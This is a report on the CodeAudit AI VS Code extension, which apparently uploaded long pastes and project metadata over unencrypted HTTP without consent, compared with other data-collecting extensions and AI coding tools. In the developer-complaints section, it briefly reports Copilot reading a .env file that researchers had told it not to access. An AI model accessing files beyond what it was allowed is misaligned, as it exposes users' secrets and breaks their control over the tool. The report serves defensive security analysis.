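The 19 extensions also collected details, including the full names of private repositories, from continuous integration servers, which automatically build and test a team's code. They didn't take source code or credentials. SC Media's *77 malicious extensions found on Open VSX marketplace* (2026) describes their purpose as speculative. An attacker could use the information to learn which companies had installed a counterfeit and which machines were worth more attention, but nobody has shown that this was the plan.

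The listings for these 19 extensions had a "Telemetry" section that disclosed most of the data they collected. Manifold compared it with the code and found that nearly everything matched, including the assurance that the extensions took no source code, passwords or tokens. The exception was a statement that the extensions sent only the names of certain continuous integration settings, never their values. The code sent both. The values were the most sensitive data they collected, since they could include the names of private projects.

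Even a completely accurate section would have done little to help someone who thought they were installing AMD's extension, because consent to share data depends partly on who will receive it, and the name was false. The extensions also gave users nothing useful in return, only a check mark in the editor's status bar and one command that opened a message box.

The operators designed each extension to keep trying for seven days if the server was unreachable, and to resume trying whenever the user restarted the editor. If every address failed, the extension could look up a new one in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of addresses. Each extension also reported whether a person had chosen it or a project's configuration had installed it automatically. Open VSX removed the 77 extensions on 3 August, but the server was still running two days later.

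After a counterfeit extension is removed, a block on its name can still cause problems for the company it imitated. On 24 August, Gooding (2026) reported in *Open VSX Unblocks Extension IDs Used in Malware Campaign* that Open VSX had taken three names off its list of malicious extensions. The real publishers were moving to claim the names.

### Three routes to a developer's data

These cases show three ways an extension can take data from a developer's machine. A working tool can collect more than it needs, as the MaliciousCorgi assistants did. Attackers can tamper with an update to a trusted tool, as with Nx Console. Or someone can publish a counterfeit under another company's name, which people or their software may then install.

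CodeAudit AI resembles the MaliciousCorgi assistants. Zargarov found in *Vibe Coding VS Code Extension Monitors All Developer Activity* that it provided the AI analysis it advertised and that the same extension did the monitoring. She describes no hijacked account and no imitation of another product. Her findings establish how the data collection reached developers' machines, but not its purpose or whether it was as extensive as MaliciousCorgi's.

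The right response to an attack depends on the route it took. When Checkmarx reports an extension to Microsoft, it says whether the whole extension seems malicious or someone has compromised particular versions of a legitimate one. After the Nx Console attack, the publisher could name one bad version and a 39-minute window, and tell everyone affected to replace their credentials. Users of a counterfeit can remove it and install the real extension.

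When a working tool collects too much data, there may be no clean version to go back to, and users can be exposed for as long as they have used it. The publisher is also in a poor position to warn users about its own product, and the AI's useful answers give them a reason to keep it installed. To work out what data may have been taken, users have to know which actions caused an upload and remember what they opened, typed or pasted.

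## October 2026: how CodeAudit AI recorded edits and uploaded pasted code

CodeAudit AI uploaded long pastes without being asked but recorded typed text in a log on the developer's own disk, so pasting mattered more for users than any other action. Zargarov describes the log as local and doesn't say that it ever left the machine, though her opening statement that the extension monitors "all developer activity" is easy to misread as meaning that it uploaded everything.

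An invented example makes the difference easier to follow. Sam works on the ordering system of Larkfield, a fictional online shop. She has installed CodeAudit AI but never asks it to review anything. One morning she copies some settings from a colleague's message and pastes them into an empty file called `staging.env`:

```
# Staging settings for the orders service
DB_HOST=orders-db.staging.internal
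DB_PORT=5432
DB_NAME=orders
DB_USER=orders_app
DB_PASSWORD=fake-Lantern-58
CACHE_HOST=cache.staging.internal
CACHE_PORT=6379
# Ask the platform team before changing these
MAX_ORDERS_PER_MINUTE=600
FRAUD_CHECK_THRESHOLD=0.85
```

The block is 300 characters long, counting line breaks, and the database password is fake. "Staging" means a test copy of a system that closely resembles the real one.

### A listener that starts with the editor

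CodeAudit AI sets up its document-change listener as the extension starts, and the listener stays active for the rest of the VS Code session. The review commands run only when a user invokes them, but the listener doesn't depend on them. It is already active when Sam pastes her settings, even though she decided not to use the AI features.

The listener covers what Zargarov calls ordinary files. That presumably excludes things like the output panel, which VS Code also treats as a text document. A plain-text settings file is an ordinary file, and Zargarov mentions no exception for files likely to hold secrets.

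For each edit, the extension collects the inserted text, the deleted text, the file name, the workspace name, the project's full path, the position of the edit, the time and a user identifier. Sam's paste would produce a record with all 300 characters, no deleted text, the file name `staging.env`, the workspace name `orders-service` and a path such as `/home/sam/larkfield/orders-service`. Even a random user identifier would link all of Sam's edits to one another. The path also contains her login name and, in this case, her employer's name.

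The change event doesn't include deleted text, so CodeAudit AI must have kept its own copy of each file's earlier contents. Many language tools do the same, but writing the deleted text to disk is much harder to explain as part of a code review.

### How the extension recognised a paste

The extension sorts edits into typing, deletion and copy/paste. It has to infer which edits are pastes, since the change event's optional reason field doesn't identify them. cljdoc's *dots.vscode.text-document-change-reason*, a reference page for ClojureScript programmers, lists only undo and redo as possible values.

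Other extension developers have run into the same problem. GitLab, which hosts software projects, wanted to stop its coding assistant from offering suggestions immediately after a user pasted something. The workaround in its *fix* compares the inserted text with the clipboard. If the two match and the change happens within a set time, the assistant treats it as a paste.

Zargarov describes a simpler rule in CodeAudit AI, which labels an edit `COPY_PASTE` when a user pastes more than roughly 50 characters. She doesn't mention the extension comparing the text with the clipboard. If the extension checked only length, it would also have labeled a long AI suggestion as a paste, or a page of code restored when the developer undid an accidental deletion.

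The extension might also have uploaded code written by AI assistants, even if the developer never pasted anything. This could matter a great deal to developers who let AI write most of their code, but it is an inference from how VS Code's change event works, and Zargarov doesn't report testing it. The result would probably vary between assistants, since some insert their output in small pieces as the model produces it. VS Code has an experimental field that can identify an AI suggestion as the source of a change, but an extension has to enable a special interface to read it.

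The length limit also has little to do with how sensitive the text is. A secret access key for Amazon's cloud service is 40 characters long, so a developer could paste one alone without reaching the limit. Pasting it with its label and the matching key ID would exceed the limit, as would pasting a typical RSA private key, which a program can use to prove its identity to a server and which is more than 1,500 characters long. The rule would miss some bare keys but catch most configuration blocks, which also show what each key is for.

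### What left the machine after the paste

After labelling Sam's edit as a paste, the extension prepares a message for its back end, even though Sam hasn't selected any code for review or chosen a command from a menu. The message contains the pasted text and details such as the file name, workspace name, project path, time and user identifier. Zargarov says the back end uses the text for "similarity analysis", which generally means comparing code with other code to find copies or close matches.

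The extension uploads all 11 lines of her settings. Whoever operates the server can now read the database's name, its address on Larkfield's network, and its username and password.

The last line is sensitive for a different reason. Suppose Larkfield gives each order a fraud score and has a person check any order that scores above 0.85. A fraudster who knew that limit and understood the scoring could keep orders just below it. Software that searches for leaked secrets would probably ignore the line, because it doesn't look like a password or key. Much of a company's valuable code contains no credentials but would show competitors or criminals how the business makes decisions.

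Programmers also often copy a function from one file to another or move a passage within a file, and any such paste that was long enough would send the company's own code to the server. Zargarov is particularly concerned about "vibe coding", in which developers have AI generate large blocks of code and paste them in without reading every line. Someone working this way could easily paste a secret without noticing.

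Over several months, the uploads could add up to a large but patchy sample of a project's code. The MaliciousCorgi assistants collected code much faster because they sent the whole file whenever a developer opened or edited it. If Sam had pasted her settings into a 1,000-line file, CodeAudit AI's automatic upload, as Zargarov describes it, would have included only the 11 pasted lines.

The extension's interactive review commands checked for consent before sending code, but Zargarov found that the automatic paste upload ran separately, without that check. By his account, the extension could therefore have kept sending Sam's pastes to the server after she refused consent. She could reasonably have concluded that no code was leaving her computer, because the review commands would have stopped working.

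A consent check protects only the requests that pass through it. Programmers can keep new features from skipping the check by accident by putting it in a single function that handles every outgoing request. Zargarov recommends that developers confirm their privacy controls cover every route by which data can leave, including background tasks. It is unclear from the missing check whether someone left it out deliberately.

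### What stayed on the disk

CodeAudit AI's local log held typed, pasted and deleted code, along with file names, project identifiers and times. Many programs keep logs to help their makers diagnose faults, but an ordinary entry might record only that a request failed at 10:42.

If Sam had typed the password by hand, VS Code would normally have reported one or a few characters at a time, so no single change would have come close to 50 characters. The password would have gone into the local log, but typing it wouldn't have triggered the automatic paste upload. The table shows how the rules Zargarov describes would apply to several common actions.

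| What Sam does | What goes into the local log | What the paste upload sends |
|---|---|---|
| Pastes the 300-character block | The whole block | The whole block |
| Types the 15-character password | The password | Nothing |
| Pastes only the 15-character password | The password | Nothing |
| Deletes the line with the password | The deleted line | Nothing |
| Cuts the whole block and pastes it into another file | The block, as deleted and then as pasted text | The whole block |

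The last row shows how a password typed by hand could still reach the server. When Sam moves the surrounding settings to another file, the password becomes part of a long paste. It could also leave her machine if she asked for a review of the code containing it. Developers therefore can't work out which passwords the extension might have uploaded just by remembering how they first entered each one.

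Deleting a secret from a file doesn't remove it from the log. If Sam realises that the password shouldn't be in `staging.env` and deletes the line, the log then contains the password twice, once in the pasted block and once in the deleted line.

The extension kept the log read-only except while adding new entries. Zargarov says this made the log less visible to users, which seems doubtful because a read-only file still appears in its folder and users can still open it. The setting would make it harder to change or empty the log by accident, but any program running under Sam's account, including her other extensions, could normally still read it. Her backup software might also copy it to another machine.

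Programmers' computers often already hold extra copies of secrets. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, analysed data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that stole secrets through tampered software packages. It counted 33,185 different secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, and at least 3,760 of the secrets still worked at the time of the analysis. On average, each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, such as settings files, build output and tools' caches.

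A thief needs only one of those copies. Malware that looked only for well-known files such as `.env` might miss CodeAudit AI's log, but the Shai-Hulud 2 malware also scanned machines more generally for secrets. GitGuardian thinks its count is too low, partly because the malware didn't reach editors' caches. But 59% of the machines were automated build and test servers, so the averages may not describe a developer's laptop well.

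### A map of the project

Separately from pastes, the extension sent project metadata to its server at start-up, when it initialised a workspace, when the developer switched to another Git branch and during scheduled background tasks. A branch is a separate version of a project where a programmer can try changes without affecting everyone else's. Sam could therefore trigger an upload just by opening her project.

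The metadata didn't include the contents of files, according to Zargarov's list. But even without them, it could reveal a lot about Sam's project.

| Metadata | Invented example | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Full project path | `/home/sam/larkfield/orders-service` | Sam's login name and probably her employer |
| Git branch | `fix-refund-bypass` | That Larkfield's refund system may have a flaw that nobody has fixed yet |
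| Repository address | A private repository in Larkfield's account | Who owns the code and where they keep it |
| Directory structure | Folders called `payments` and `fraud-rules` | Where to look for the most sensitive code |
| Dependencies | The names and versions of outside packages | Which published security flaws might affect the project |

The extension also sent the workspace name and project statistics. The 19 more intrusive counterfeits on Open VSX collected some similar information, including the repository's owner and current branch. CodeAudit AI also sent the directory structure and dependencies, which would be more useful to someone planning to attack the software itself.

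The repository address and the list of dependencies can carry more risk than they appear to. Some developers put an access token in the address so that they don't have to keep logging in. If CodeAudit AI sent the address exactly as Git stored it, it would have sent the token too. Zargarov doesn't say whether the extension removed such tokens. A list of dependencies may include the names of a company's internal packages. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names in a public catalogue and hope that the company's build system downloads it by mistake.

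Each automatic paste upload included the workspace name and project path. The uploaded metadata included both as well, along with the repository address, so the server's operator could match Sam's pasted password with her employer's repository. A password is much more useful to a thief who knows which company it belongs to and which system it opens.

Even then, the thief might need a way into Larkfield's network before using it, because the address `orders-db.staging.internal` would normally work only from inside. If Sam had pasted the address of a cloud database that accepted connections from anywhere, the pasted block alone could have been enough to connect.

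### What plain HTTP adds

The extension sent all of this traffic to one address written into its code. Zargarov lists the server's IP address as 65.1.14.40, which network administrators can look for in their logs. The extension used plain HTTP, so people other than the server's operator could have intercepted the data.

Unlike plain HTTP, HTTPS encrypts data, lets a program check that it has reached the right server, and detects changes made along the way. It does this using a system called TLS.

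If Sam pasted her settings while working in a café, the operator of the café's Wi-Fi could read the password. If the network was open, anyone nearby with suitable equipment could too. So could the café's internet provider and the operators of other networks between Sam and the server. A virtual private network (VPN) would hide the password from the café, but the password would usually travel unencrypted from the VPN provider's server to the back end.

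HTTPS would have protected Sam from these people, but not from the operator of CodeAudit AI's server, because the server had to read the code to analyse it.

In one respect, plain HTTP is worse than the disabled certificate checks that Edirimannage and colleagues found in 60 extensions. An attacker had to impersonate the server to exploit those, but can read plain HTTP just by listening to the traffic, and Sam would have no way of noticing.

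The traffic also included authentication tokens. After a user logs in, a server often issues a token, which the user's software sends with later requests instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who copies the token can usually act as that user until it expires or the server cancels it. These tokens were presumably for CodeAudit AI's own service, not for a user's GitHub account or company database. The risk from a stolen token would then depend on the service. If it stored past reviews, for example, a thief might be able to read them and the code they discussed.

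An attacker who controls part of the network can change traffic as well as read it. If one of Sam's colleagues asks CodeAudit AI for a review, the attacker could alter the reply to describe a serious flaw as harmless, recommend a fix that introduces a new flaw, or suggest installing a package that the attacker controls. The altered reply would look like a genuine review in the editor, so the colleague would have little reason to doubt its source.

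Tampering would do more damage if the extension carried out instructions in its server's replies, for example by running a command, but Zargarov doesn't describe CodeAudit AI doing this. She found that the extension made it possible to intercept and change its traffic, but she doesn't report finding anyone who had done either.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

An exposed password is dangerous only while it works. Larkfield could change Sam's password within minutes of learning about the upload, but many organisations leave leaked credentials in use for years.

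Some of the best recent evidence comes from Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked secrets. Its researchers searched an August 2025 copy of 224 million public GitHub repositories that others had assembled for training AI models. In late July 2026, they tested the credentials they had found with the services that issued them, and 543,699 still worked. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives their median age as 784 days (a little over two years). One in ten had been exposed for more than 6.3 years, and the oldest dated from 2009.

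The researchers could calculate ages only for credentials that still worked, so the median excludes those already cancelled and doesn't mean that a typical leaked credential works for two years. It does show that many very old leaks remain usable. The researchers dated each leak by the last change to the file, so some credentials may be older than they appear.

Database logins like Sam's were common. Truffle Security found 51,067 working connection strings for MongoDB databases. A connection string contains a database's address, username and password on one line, so it exposes much the same information as Sam's settings. Cybernews' *Hackers have it too easy* also reports 11,465 working strings for Postgres databases and 1,806 for MySQL. Together, the three types make up about 12% of all the working credentials.

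GitHub's push protection blocks some secrets when developers try to publish them. Truffle Security found that it roughly halves the rate at which the types it recognises reach public code. But it doesn't block database connection strings by default, and 51.8% of the working credentials were of types that the default settings let through. It also checks only what developers send to GitHub, so it can't stop an extension from sending pasted code directly to its own server.

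How long a leaked credential keeps working depends heavily on who issued it. *Репозитории на GitHub раскрывают более 543 000 учетных данных* (2026), an account of the same research in the Russian magazine Хакер, reports that only one of 101,886 exposed tokens for npm, a catalogue of JavaScript packages, still worked. For Google Cloud service accounts, which programs use to log in to Google's servers, 69,041 of 126,963 credentials worked, or 54%. A company like Larkfield usually sets its own database passwords, so if Sam's password leaks, there may be no outside provider to cancel it, and someone at Larkfield would have to notice the leak and cancel it themselves.

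GitGuardian's figures are much larger because they include many secrets that the company couldn't confirm would work, whereas Truffle Security's include only credentials that passed a test. GitGuardian detected 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Both companies sell products that address this problem, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to it.

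GitGuardian has also tracked one group of secrets over time, which better shows how often people cancel them. Of the secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked a year later. The company suggests that organisations hesitate to change old credentials because they have copied them into so many systems that changing one could break something.

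The private keys for GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on repositories, can last even longer because they work until someone deletes them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* reports that GitGuardian tested 4,802 leaked keys and found that 474, about 10%, still worked. Those keys belonged to 440 apps, 72% of which could read the contents of private repositories. By the rule Zargarov describes, CodeAudit AI would have uploaded any such key that a developer pasted into VS Code to its server, because the keys are far longer than 50 characters.

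These studies looked at secrets that anyone could find on the internet. Far fewer people would have been able to see a paste sent to CodeAudit AI, so a criminal was presumably less likely to find any particular password. But nobody was watching CodeAudit AI's uploads to warn its users, as some companies do for public leaks. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million free email alerts in 2025 to developers who had published secrets, and GitHub forwards some leaked tokens to the companies that issued them so that those companies can cancel them.

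Private projects are also more likely to contain secrets. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored in 2025, compared with 5.6% of public ones. It believes developers are less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see. Sam pasted her password into a private project for the same reason, and without a warning she would have no particular reason to change it.

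## What the report establishes: spyware or an undisclosed feature?

Akamai's report is good evidence that CodeAudit AI collected code without telling its users, but much weaker evidence about why. Zargarov describes a "stealth collection mechanism" but doesn't call the extension spyware, and she accepts that some of its functions "may support legitimate features". Both descriptions fit the code she found. Most of the evidence that could show why the extension collected code is on a server that no outside researcher is known to have examined.

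### What Akamai found and what it left out

Zargarov describes the extension itself in detail and names the file that contains the logging code (`src/logger/logger.ts`). She also lists its behaviour under three attack tactics: persistence, collection and exfiltration (moving data out). Those terms describe what code does, whatever its purpose, and an honest AI assistant could fit all three.

Most of these findings seem to come from reading the code. Zargarov traces the path from a paste to a network request, but doesn't describe pasting a test passage and recording what the extension sent. This is a small weakness, because code that passes text to a fixed address will normally send it if the server is reachable. But reading the extension's code can't show what happened to the text on the server.

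In July 2026, investigators found that Grok Build, then a command-line coding tool from SpaceXAI (the SpaceX business behind the Grok models), had been uploading users' projects to cloud storage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok's CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* quotes an analysis that claimed proof of "transmission, acceptance, and storage". Nobody appears to have published proof that data uploaded by CodeAudit AI was stored.

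Zargarov gives no install count for CodeAudit AI, and none seems to be public elsewhere. The extension could have had a few dozen installs, like some of the counterfeits, or over a million, like MaliciousCorgi.

The report also doesn't give version numbers, the date of the analysis or the date the collection began, so users can't tell whether their own copy behaves as Zargarov describes. A company searching its network logs for the server's address wouldn't know how far back to look.

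Zargarov gives the server's address and one purpose for it, similarity analysis. She doesn't say whether it stored the pasted code, for how long, or who could read it. The purpose is only a weak clue to whether the code was stored, because a service that compares each paste with public code can discard the paste afterwards, but one that compares users' pastes with each other has to keep them, or at least fingerprints of them.

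Zargarov doesn't link any stolen password or copied project to the extension, and she doesn't mention contacting its publisher or Microsoft. Security researchers often contact both before publishing and print any reply so that readers can judge the explanation. A developer's explanation can matter a lot, as it did in the Material Theme case. CodeAudit AI's publisher doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

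### How far to trust the source

All of this evidence comes from one company, Akamai, which sells related security products. Zargarov ends by recommending Akamai API Security, which she says will flag and block traffic to back ends like this one before code leaves a company's network. Akamai also sells Code Guardian, a security product for AI-assisted programming.

Two months earlier, Akamai had published its report on the risks of AI use at work. In the announcement, Akamai executive Or Eshed argued that companies had designed their older defences against data leaks for file transfers and emails, and that sensitive data now leaks in pieces through AI prompts, personal accounts and agents. The report's warning about extensions concerns those for browsers, so it isn't evidence of how common CodeAudit AI's behaviour is among extensions for code editors.

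Akamai's commercial interest is more likely to have affected the report's emphasis, as in its sweeping opening, than its details. Anyone with a copy of the extension can check those details, so inventing them would have been risky.

Such checks have become easier. In June 2026 VirusTotal (2026) added an AI analysis, made by the company Knostic, that labels each VS Code package benign, suspicious or malicious. A label wouldn't settle much here, because automated analysis can miss uploads, as Koi's automated summary of ChatMoss did. A programmer could follow the paste upload through the code by hand, as Zargarov did, but no one seems to have published a second analysis.

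### Two readings of the same code

One reason to consider CodeAudit AI covert surveillance is that its paste upload skipped the consent check. Its review commands had that check, so whoever built them knew that sending code requires permission.

Users also had almost no way of finding out what the extension collected. Zargarov found no published overview of its telemetry or data collection, and the GitHub repository it referred to was unavailable when she looked. She doesn't describe the extension showing users any result from the similarity analysis. If it never did, the upload had no obvious benefit for them.

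The extension also keeps a local log of actual code, which looks more like a record of someone's work than an error log.

There is also a strong case that this was a badly built feature. An extension built to steal secrets could have opened `.env` files directly, as the malware in Nx Console did, or sent whole files, as the MaliciousCorgi assistants did. CodeAudit AI automatically uploaded only long pastes, and Zargarov doesn't report the extension sending the much fuller local log anywhere.

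Zargarov mentions similarity analysis and project indexing as possible legitimate purposes for the data collection. A code reviewer can use similarity analysis to check whether a pasted passage comes from a project whose licence restricts reuse, or repeats a function that already exists. Project indexing, which builds a searchable map of a codebase, could explain why the extension sent the folder structure and dependencies. Sending them again after a branch change would keep the map up to date.

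The extension's use of plain HTTP also fits this reading, because anyone monitoring a company's network could see exactly what it was sending, and a careful thief would want to hide that. But a careless thief might not bother, so poor workmanship is compatible with either reading.

The offline repository and sparse documentation are weak evidence of spyware, since repositories go offline for many reasons and small projects often have little documentation. The working review function isn't much of a defence either, because the MaliciousCorgi assistants also worked.

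Older versions of the extension would be among the best evidence on this question. If the publisher added the paste upload first and a consent check for the review commands later, the lack of a check for pastes could plausibly be a simple oversight. If an early version required consent before uploading pastes and a later one didn't, the change would be much harder to excuse. The server's code and records could show whether it returned any similarity results, kept the pastes or grouped them by user.

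Researchers could also paste a decoy password that raises an alarm if anyone tries to use it. An alarm would be strong evidence of misuse, though the culprit could be someone else on the network path, since they can read anything sent over plain HTTP. The absence of an alarm would prove very little, because a thief might wait to use the password or might only want the code.

The user's exposure is the same whether the upload was a spying tool or a clumsy feature. In the invented example, Sam's database password travelled unencrypted to someone else's server, and Sam has to replace it even if the operator is honest, because an honest operator can still suffer a break-in. Intent affects how likely misuse is, and it matters when Microsoft decides whether to treat an extension as malware. CodeAudit AI meets Edirimannage and colleagues' definition of "privacy-invasive" in either case.

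### CodeAudit AI and MaliciousCorgi

The table compares CodeAudit AI with its closest precedent, the two MaliciousCorgi assistants.

| | CodeAudit AI | MaliciousCorgi |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A paste of more than roughly 50 characters; for metadata, start-up, branch changes and a schedule | Opening or editing a file, or a command from the server |
| Data taken | The pasted text and project metadata | Whole files, up to 50 more on command, and usage data |
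| Remote control | None reported | The server could request files |
| Encryption | None | Unclear; the Base64 encoding gave no secrecy |
| Disclosure | No documentation of data collection found | Hidden from users, according to Koi |
| Known installs | No figure published | 1,492,620 for the two extensions |

The most important difference between MaliciousCorgi and CodeAudit AI is remote control. MaliciousCorgi's operators could request more data at any time, so nobody could tell from the extension's code alone what a given user had lost. In CodeAudit AI, as Zargarov describes it, fixed rules determined what left the machine. A user who had a copy of the version they had installed and remembered well what they had pasted could make a reasonable list of what was exposed.

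CodeAudit AI looks worse than MaliciousCorgi on encryption, but its uploads were smaller and the number of developers it reached is unknown, so the evidence doesn't support equating the two.

### How ordinary assistants differ

Mainstream AI assistants routinely send code off the user's machine, and some keep it. The published terms of GitHub Copilot and the editor Cursor, two of the most widely used, should help to show what is acceptable and whether CodeAudit AI went beyond it.

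GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) explains the changes to Copilot's terms that took effect on 24 April 2026, and a companion post lists the data involved. For Cursor, the main sources are its help page *Privacy and data*, as it stood in late November 2026, and a June version of its more detailed *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

| | GitHub Copilot | Cursor |
|---|---|---|
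| What it sends | Prompts, code snippets and the code around the cursor | Prompts and relevant code; the whole codebase in small chunks if the user chooses to index it |
| When | While the user is working with Copilot | When the user uses an AI feature or indexes a project |
| Training | On by default for Free, Pro and Pro+; never for Business and Enterprise | Never in Privacy Mode; otherwise possible |
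| Storage | No period given in the two posts | In Privacy Mode, most model providers agree not to keep data; otherwise Cursor may store it |
| How to refuse training | Opt out under "Privacy" in the settings | Turn on Privacy Mode under "General" in the settings |

The data that Copilot may use for training overlaps with the metadata CodeAudit AI collects. Copilot's data includes file names, repository structure and how the user moves around the repository. GitHub says it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the copies stored on its servers. But the code Copilot processes while someone uses it in a private repository can go into training unless that person has opted out.

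Opting out stops only future collection for training, and Copilot still sends code afterwards. In Europe, GitHub treats AI development as a "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require asking users first, although they can object.

Cursor's Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and administrators can prevent members from turning it off. Even in this mode, a provider may keep prompts that trigger its abuse detection, and some models require the provider to retain data, though those models are off until an administrator approves them. Users who supply their own API key fall under their provider's terms, but their requests still go through Cursor's back end.

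These promises can change. Cursor used to state that the readable code it received for indexing ceased to exist after each request, and that it might store file names and embeddings (lists of numbers that let software search code by meaning). *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, records that Cursor removed both statements on 29 August. Users no longer have the written assurance, though its removal doesn't prove that Cursor handles code differently.

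Other edits were minor. In July, Cursor added SpaceXAI to the list of providers whose policies users should read, and in September it added Meta, according to two ConductAtlas records. SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, renamed it Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The terms in the table predate the new name.

Disclosure and user choice separate these tools from CodeAudit AI, not the amount of code sent. Cursor can send an entire project when indexing it, far more than a few long pastes. But Cursor's users choose to index, and companies can read Cursor's *Privacy and Data Governance* to see what data goes where before they approve the tool. CodeAudit AI's users had no published account of the paste upload and no reported way to refuse it.

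The difference between Copilot and CodeAudit AI is less clear when it comes to training. A Copilot user who missed the announcement in spring 2026 may not know that GitHub can train on their code. But they chose a tool that visibly sends code to an AI model, and they can look up the terms and change the setting. CodeAudit AI's paste upload didn't meet even this fairly low standard of consent.

The earlier Grok Build tool didn't meet it either, despite having a large company behind it. In one test it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, roughly 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The Pragmatic Engineer contrasts this with other AI agents, which normally send only the parts of a project they have read for the task.

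SpaceXAI responded within days. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had turned off data retention by default from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It also published the tool's source code, which lets anyone check what the published version sends. But Willison found only one entry in the project's change history, so outsiders couldn't trace how the uploads came about.

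Axios still couldn't establish how many users were affected, which versions uploaded their projects, how long the company stored the data, or whether anyone had looked at it. Most of the same information is missing for CodeAudit AI. A known company that responds publicly can promise to delete the data, but its customers have no obvious way to verify that it has.

### What developers complain about

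Many developers who write about privacy online are unsure what their AI tools do with code. For *Impossible to hide secret*, researchers collected 1.1 million Reddit posts. An AI model picked out 3,801 that might concern security or privacy in AI coding tools. Two of the researchers read all of these, and the team settled on 446 as relevant.

Of the 446 posts, 194 raised privacy issues, and 89 of those (45.9%) concerned a lack of transparency, which covers uncertainty about what a tool does rather than a confirmed leak. Just over half of the 89 expressed general worries about privacy. The rest concerned vague policies or settings that collected data by default.

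Only about eight posts reported data sent without explicit consent, the closest match to CodeAudit AI's paste upload. One of them is the complaint about VS Code's own traffic. The paper gives the same Reddit identifier for that post and for a quotation about Anthropic's data policy, so the original may be hard to trace.

The researchers tried to reproduce some of the complaints but didn't confirm them all. In one test, after two rounds of debugging a database connection, Copilot read a `.env` file that they had told it not to access. But people who post on Reddit may differ from those who use the same tools at work under company rules, and a popular tool will attract more complaints simply because more people use it.

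Privacy also looks like a smaller concern when researchers don't specifically select posts about it. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2026), in *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE*, sorted 14,714 posts from Cursor's forum into nine categories. Privacy and security wasn't among the five largest, the smallest of which had 5.3% of the posts. Users complained mostly about usability, prices and reliability.

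Of 1,318 Reddit comments in which developers gave each other practical suggestions, 345 recommended changing a tool's settings, while only 24 recommended monitoring extensions and other add-ons. Changing settings would have done little against CodeAudit AI's paste upload, which ignored the extension's only consent check.

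## October to December 2026: removal, clean-up and prevention

By early December 2026, neither Microsoft nor the extension's publisher appeared to have responded publicly to Zargarov's findings. No other researchers had published a follow-up, and nobody had reported whether CodeAudit AI was still on the Marketplace or whether Microsoft had blocked it.

Users can check for CodeAudit AI on RemovedPackages, the page where Microsoft posts its latest Marketplace removals. A missing Marketplace listing would be weaker evidence that Microsoft had removed it, because publishers can also withdraw their own extensions. VS Code uninstalls existing copies of an extension that Microsoft removes as malware, but copies can keep running after a publisher withdraws one. In November 2020, for example, Microsoft withdrew one of its own extensions, for an older version-control system, and told users they could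 keep using it without support. If CodeAudit AI's publisher withdrew it, installed copies could keep uploading pastes for as long as the server accepted them.

Automatic uninstallation also removes the most visible sign that the extension was installed. A developer who checked the extension list after a block would not see CodeAudit AI, even if it had been running for months.

A block may not keep the code out permanently, either. Datadog's *Introducing IDE-SHEPHERD* (2026) describes how researchers reinstalled a removed extension for a test. VS Code blocked the original package but accepted it after they changed the extension's name in `package.json`.

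### Cleaning up an affected machine

Zargarov addresses her recommendations to security teams and extension developers, and they don't include clean-up steps for users. These steps follow from the behaviour she describes:

1. Disconnect the computer from the network, so that the extension can't send anything when VS Code opens.
2. Look in the list of installed extensions for an identifier ending in `codeaudit-ai`, and note its version number. Check any other computers and remote servers used for the same work, because each may have its own copy.
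3. Find the local log and copy it to an encrypted drive.
4. Uninstall the extension and restart VS Code.
5. Search firewall and proxy records for connections to 65.1.14.40, the server's address.
6. Replace every secret that anyone typed, pasted or deleted in VS Code while the extension was running.
7. Delete the log and every copy of it, including any in backups.

Copying the log before uninstalling the extension avoids losing it, because the log could be in the extension's own folder, which VS Code deletes along with the extension. The log could also be in the project or in one of the editor's storage folders. A developer can look for it by searching the disk for an unusual but harmless phrase they recently deleted from a file. Searching for a password from the command line is a bad idea because the terminal may save the search in its history, creating another copy of the password.

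The log is dangerous to keep, but it is probably the best record of what the extension uploaded. Sam, the developer in the invented example, could search it for pastes of more than roughly 50 characters and find her 300-character settings block, with the file name and time. The log is less conclusive for typed passwords, because she would still have to work out whether they were later uploaded in a longer paste or a review.

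Network records can confirm that uploads took place. Because the extension used plain HTTP, a proxy that stores the contents of web traffic might even have the pasted text. Most companies keep only addresses, times and amounts of data, which could still help distinguish a long paste from a routine metadata upload. If the extension connected directly to the IP address, records of domain name lookups wouldn't show the connection.

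Finding no connections doesn't clear a laptop that someone also used at home or in a café. An address can also change owners, so a connection from years ago might have nothing to do with CodeAudit AI.

Replacing a secret means creating a new one, switching every system to it and cancelling the old one. Deleting the old secret from the file isn't enough. Sam should start with secrets that she pasted in long blocks and that work from anywhere on the internet, such as cloud keys. She should also check whether anyone has used the old credentials from an unfamiliar address, which is the most direct way to find out whether a leak led to a break-in. If she had a CodeAudit AI account, she should end its sessions and change any password she also used elsewhere.

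This is a smaller job than the one Nx Console's users faced. Silva reports that the advisory for that attack told them to replace every credential on the disk, because the malware had searched for credentials there. Zargarov doesn't describe CodeAudit AI opening credential files on its own, so an SSH key that Sam never opened in the editor is probably safe from this extension. Without the log, though, she would have to assume that the extension had captured every secret in the files she edited.

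Some exposed information can't be replaced. Larkfield, Sam's fictional employer, could change its fraud threshold of 0.85 and quickly fix the refund flaw revealed by a branch name. It could also guard against malicious substitutes for its internal packages by setting its build system to fetch them only from its own catalogue, but it couldn't make the rest of its code secret again.

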